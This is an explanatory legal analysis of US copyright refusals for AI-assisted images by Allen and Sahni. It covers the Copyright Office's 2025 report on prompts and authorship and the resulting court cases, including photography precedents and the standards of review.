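Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, lawyers at the firm Skadden, thought in *Copyright Office Rejects Application for AI-Generated Work Based on a Photograph* that SURYAST arguably involved more human authorship than Zarya or *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, whose makers had relied heavily on their prompts. This seems right if we compare only the images. Sahni's picture contains a composition he framed with a camera, and courts have protected that kind of choice since *Burrow-Giles*.

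The objection supports a claim to the parts of the photograph that remain visible, but not the registration he asked for. He wanted copyright in the whole picture, including brushstrokes and colours that he had neither made nor specified.

Levi and colleagues doubted that Sahni could have made such a claim. They thought the picture relied too heavily on what RAGHAV had generated for him to simply disclaim the AI components. Yet the Office accepted such a disclaimer for *Rose Enigma*, where Kashtanova's pen drawing also existed before the software used it. The Board's reasoning about separate fixation would seem to exclude that drawing too. The clearest difference between the two applications is that only Kashtanova disclaimed the non-human expression.

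The Office was willing to register works on those terms. In a footnote to the SURYAST decision, the Board wrote that the Office had granted about 100 applications so far in 2023 for works containing AI-generated material that the applicants had disclaimed. That is a tiny share of the applications the Office receives each year, though some applicants may not have disclosed their use of AI. The Board did not say how many similar claims the Office had refused or how much of each work the registrations covered, so the figure is little help to an applicant in Sahni's position.

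### The same image abroad

India registered SURYAST in November 2020 with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors. It later issued a withdrawal notice, but Chawla found the work still on the register after the American decision. Canada registered it on 1 December 2021 through an automated system that does not examine claims. In July 2024 CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, asked the Federal Court to strike out the Canadian entry or at least remove RAGHAV as an author. The case, *CIPPIC v. Sahni*, was still undecided when Music Publishers Canada filed submissions on 15 July 2026, arguing that only a human can be an author.

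## The Office's 2025 report and the lawsuits by Allen and Sahni

The Copyright Office had refused registration for both pictures by the end of 2023, but it did not set out its general view of AI authorship at length until January 2025. It had asked the public for comments and received more than 10,000, about half of them on what copyright should cover. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the vast majority of commenters agreed that existing law was adequate and that material made wholly by AI has no copyright. They disagreed about output that a person had contributed to.

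The Office recommended no change in the law. It concluded that people who use AI to assist their own creativity keep their copyright, but that nobody has copyright in material whose expression they did not sufficiently control. It found that prompts alone do not give enough control, "based on the functioning of current generally available technology".

The Office's main reason was that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas" (quoted in IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art*, 2026). Revising a prompt many times does not help, because a user who settles on an output has only accepted the system's interpretation, which the Office called "authorship by adoption". The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* likens this to claiming copyright in a work one has found rather than created.

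The Office still cited the unpredictability of AI output, but now as evidence of who controls the picture rather than as a test in itself. If one prompt can produce a dozen different pictures, the prompt did not determine the differences between them. This argument is better than the one in the Zarya letter, though it depends on how a particular tool behaves at a particular time.

Under the report, people can still claim copyright in their own work that remains perceptible in the output, as Kashtanova did with the drawing behind *Rose Enigma*. They can also claim a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, or creative changes they made to it.

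By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, and a year later the government said the number was in the thousands. Allen wanted copyright in an image that Midjourney generated from his prompts, a claim the report does not support.

### Allen's complaint

Allen had sued Perlmutter and the Office in the federal district court in Colorado on 26 September 2024. In *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (2024), he alleged that other people were copying his picture and that this had crushed his ability to make money from it. A man in Australia had used the whole image in his own artwork and written on Facebook that "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred". Someone else was selling a reproduction on Etsy.

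PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* quotes Allen saying the refusal left him "with no recourse" against such people. That overstates the problem, since he can still sue them, though without a registration certificate to support his case.

In the complaint, Allen said he had imagined women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera in a grand theatre. After each prompt, he studied the four images Midjourney returned, worked out which of his instructions it had followed, and added, deleted or rephrased words. He estimated that this took 114.4 hours, based on one minute to generate each of 624 sets of images and ten minutes to review it.

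Allen compared himself to a film director asking a cameraman for take after take, and pointed out that the record for a scene with dialogue is 148 takes. The comparison weakens his case as much as it supports it, because he wrote that a director in this position would conclude that the cameraman "either refuses to understand or is too incompetent", and would replace him. Allen also wrote that Midjourney sometimes ignored parts of his instructions, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it "simply executed the detailed guidance" he gave it.

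A cameraman remembers earlier takes, but the US Copyright Office argued in its reply to Allen that nothing in the record suggests his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. At each stage he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again.

Allen may also have been too late to add facts in his complaint. A court reviewing an agency decision normally looks only at the administrative record, the papers the agency had when it decided. Allen cited exceptions to this rule, but the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the Colorado court, allows them only in "extremely limited" circumstances.

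In April 2025, Allen's lawyer asked to withdraw because Allen had not been able to pay all of his legal bills, according to *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Law360's running record of the case. A judge refused, and within days Allen had hired the lawyer who represented Thaler. Thaler named a machine as the author, which is nearly the opposite of Allen's claim that he was the author and Midjourney was only his tool.

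### Photography and chance

On 25 August 2025 Allen moved for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. His motion, as summarised in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), relies heavily on photography. Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde even though he used a camera and had assistants. Allen argued that "unintentional and unforeseen results are a cornerstone of copyrightable works", and that the Office was trying to "police a creator's methods". He said that if the Office applied its approach consistently, many works it has already registered would lose their copyright.

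The government opposed Allen on 16 January 2026 and filed a cross-motion asking the judge to rule for the Office. It agreed that someone can use a machine and still be an author, and that authors need not make a work with their own hands. But it argued that Allen had misread the photography cases, because photographers own only the parts of an image that reflect their decisions about things such as pose, lighting and background.

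*Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a case Allen cites, supports the government here. The First Circuit held that a photographer's copyright in a picture of a father carrying his daughter piggyback did not cover the pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The court also noted that the case did not involve a moment caught by luck, so *Harney* does little to settle how copyright treats chance.

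On the role of chance, Allen cited *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings. The court remarked that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might make an accidental variation, and could then "adopt it as his and copyright it". Allen argued that he had adopted Midjourney's unexpected results in the same way. The government replied that the remark was not necessary to the decision and that, in any case, the copyist in the example makes the variation with his own hand. Allen conceded in his motion that picking out a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

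The government's argument is stronger than Allen's. A photographer who captures lightning did not make it, but did choose where to stand, where to point the camera and when to press the shutter. Allen chose among finished images, which is more like picking a favourite from another photographer's pictures.

Allen's complaint about a double standard is stronger. Photographers can usually register a whole photograph without listing the parts they did not create, and a court separates those parts out later if somebody copies the picture. The Office would not register any of Allen's picture unless he disclaimed the Midjourney image. It explained that applicants need not disclaim obvious things, such as facts and ideas, but that nobody could tell from Allen's picture or application that software had generated most of it. That is a reasonable ground for requiring disclosure, but a weaker one for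 making an applicant give up a disputed claim before any court has considered it.

### Directing and suggesting

The government also relied on cases in which one person told another what to make. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man gave a printing firm a set of maps and told it in detail how to combine them. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author because the printers had not changed the substance of what he gave them. It said that work done on an author's behalf must be "rote or mechanical transcription".

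Two other claimants had contributed too little to be authors. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a woman who had told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, the claimant was a builder who had given a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings.

Under this approach, the number of instructions matters less than how much they leave to the other party. The government cited Midjourney's user guide to show that prompts leave a great deal to the software. According to the guide, the system "works best with simple, short sentences", "anything you leave out will be randomized", and a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

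The government's examples included a prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. Kashtanova had asked for an "elderly" woman in the image of Raya, but the woman it showed did not look elderly.

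Most of these prompts are short, so they are only indirect evidence about Allen, who revised his hundreds of times. The government answered that no written description of a complex picture is complete, and that Midjourney would randomise whatever Allen's prompt left out. This is true, but it would count against any prompt, even one that specified nearly everything a viewer would notice. The better answer is that Allen withheld his prompts, so the judge cannot compare what he asked for with what he got.

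The government also limited its argument to the tool Allen had used. It said in a footnote that the case does not concern models released in early 2025, which let people edit an image step by step in plain English. A ruling against Allen on this evidence would therefore have little bearing on somebody using those models.

### Whether the Office invented a test

Allen's broadest argument is that the Office invented a stricter rule for AI. In his motion, he accused the Office of turning "musings by the Register of Copyrights" from the 1960s into a legal requirement. He argued that the correct standard is the minimal creativity required by *Feist*, and that his picture easily meets it because it "literally won a state art competition".

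The government replied that the Office had found most of the creative expression was not Allen's, and had never found the picture insufficiently creative. The Supreme Court had drawn this distinction in 1989, in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, when it described an author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". In the government's view, the Register's question about computers is only a plainer statement of the same principle.

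The government was less consistent about whether an artist's process matters. It argued that Allen's hours of effort were irrelevant, quoting *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), in which Neil Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge, wrote that courts assessing originality "look only at the final product, not the process". Yet the Office refused Allen's claim solely because of his process, and would presumably have registered the same picture if he had painted it. These positions are compatible only if process is irrelevant to whether a work is original but relevant to who made it. That distinction is sensible, but *Meshwerks* does not settle whether process is relevant to who made a work.

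The law professor Edward Lee supports Allen with an argument from the Constitution, which lets Congress grant copyrights to promote progress. In *Comment of Professor Edward Lee to Artificial Intelligence Study*, Lee (2023) urged the Office to return to that purpose and argued that under *Feist* a person is an author if they contribute at least minimal creativity to the origination of the work. According to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case, in support of Allen on 3 September 2025.

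Lee's argument is open to the same objection as Bishop's brief in Thaler's case, since *Feist* also limits copyright to the parts of a work that are original to the author. The purpose of promoting progress does not settle the matter either, because commenters on the Office's study disagreed about the effect of protecting AI output. Some argued that it would encourage more works, while others feared that a flood of AI output would discourage human artists. In response to a related claim by Allen, the government added that the Constitution gives Congress the power to create copyrights but does not itself give anyone a copyright.

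The government also has a fallback if it loses part of the argument about prompts. Because Allen disclaimed nothing, the Office could still defend its refusal if the judge decided that he was the author of the composition but not of the faces, dresses and architecture. The government pointed out that Allen barely mentioned the disclaimer requirement in his motion.

### Sahni's lawsuit

Sahni sued on 8 May 2026 through his company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises LLC, in the federal district court for the Central District of California. *Copyright Office Sued Over Rejection Of AI 'Starry Night' Art* (Moreno, 2026) called the suit the latest action in a "yearslong fight". According to CIPPIC, Sahni has described his efforts to register the picture in several countries as "legal test cases".

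Sahni's complaint, which PetaPixel quotes, largely repeats what he told the Review Board. He says he set the layout by taking the photograph, then chose the style of *The Starry Night* and used RAGHAV to apply it.

IP & Media Law Updates, a law firm's blog, suggests that these facts may give Sahni a stronger case than Allen's, because under the 2025 report copyright protects human work that is perceptible in AI output. The blog also questions what Sahni would have to disclaim, since both the photograph and the choice of style were his.

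The Office might answer that Sahni could have disclaimed the brushstrokes and the new colours, as Kashtanova disclaimed what the software had added to *Rose Enigma*.

The wording of Sahni's complaint may cause him more trouble. He says he used RAGHAV to "retain the baseline elements but add these additional creative features". That comes close to describing a derivative work, though he had told the Review Board that *SURYAST* was not one. The added features are also the part that RAGHAV generated.

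Sahni's lawyers also accuse the Office of applying a blanket rule instead of considering the facts of his case. This describes the Board's decision poorly, since the Board dealt separately with the photograph, the style image and the strength setting. A more promising complaint would be that the Office gave him no credit for the visible parts of his photograph but registered the visible parts of Kashtanova's drawing. The Office would probably answer that only Kashtanova had limited the claim.

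### What a win would bring

Both men are asking a court to set aside a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, so their chances depend partly on how closely the judges examine the Office's work. Allen argues that *Loper Bright* entitles him to fresh review of both the law and the facts. The government accepts that judges interpret the Copyright Act for themselves, but says they must still defer to the Office when it uses a settled standard to judge a particular application. The Office's findings of fact need only be supported by evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate.

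Whether someone who only writes prompts can ever be an author looks like a question of law, which a judge can answer independently. But the Office has the advantage on whether Allen's prompts determined this picture, because that is mostly a question of fact. Allen therefore needs the judge to find that the Office used the wrong standard, not merely that it misjudged how much he had done.

Even then, Allen might not get a certificate. His complaint asked the court to order the Office to register the picture, but the government says that a court reviewing a refusal under the Act cannot do this. It cited *Atari Games v. Oman* (1992), in which the D.C. Circuit had Atari's application sent back to the Register again for "renewed consideration". It also cited *Nova Stylings v. Ladd* (1983), in which the Ninth Circuit agreed that a district court had no jurisdiction to compel registration. That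 case could matter more to Sahni, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the court in California.

The value of a fresh review would depend on why the Office lost. If a judge held that the Office had misread the Copyright Act, it would have to reconsider the claim under the correct reading. If the judge found only that the Office's explanation was inadequate, it could refuse the claim again with better reasons. IP & Media Law Updates argues that even this narrower result could help artists who use AI deliberately, because the Office would have to examine each person's creative control more closely.

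The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling on Allen's motion in the second or third quarter of 2026. The motion was still pending on 7 July, when another firm, Romano Law, published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Sahni had sued two months earlier.
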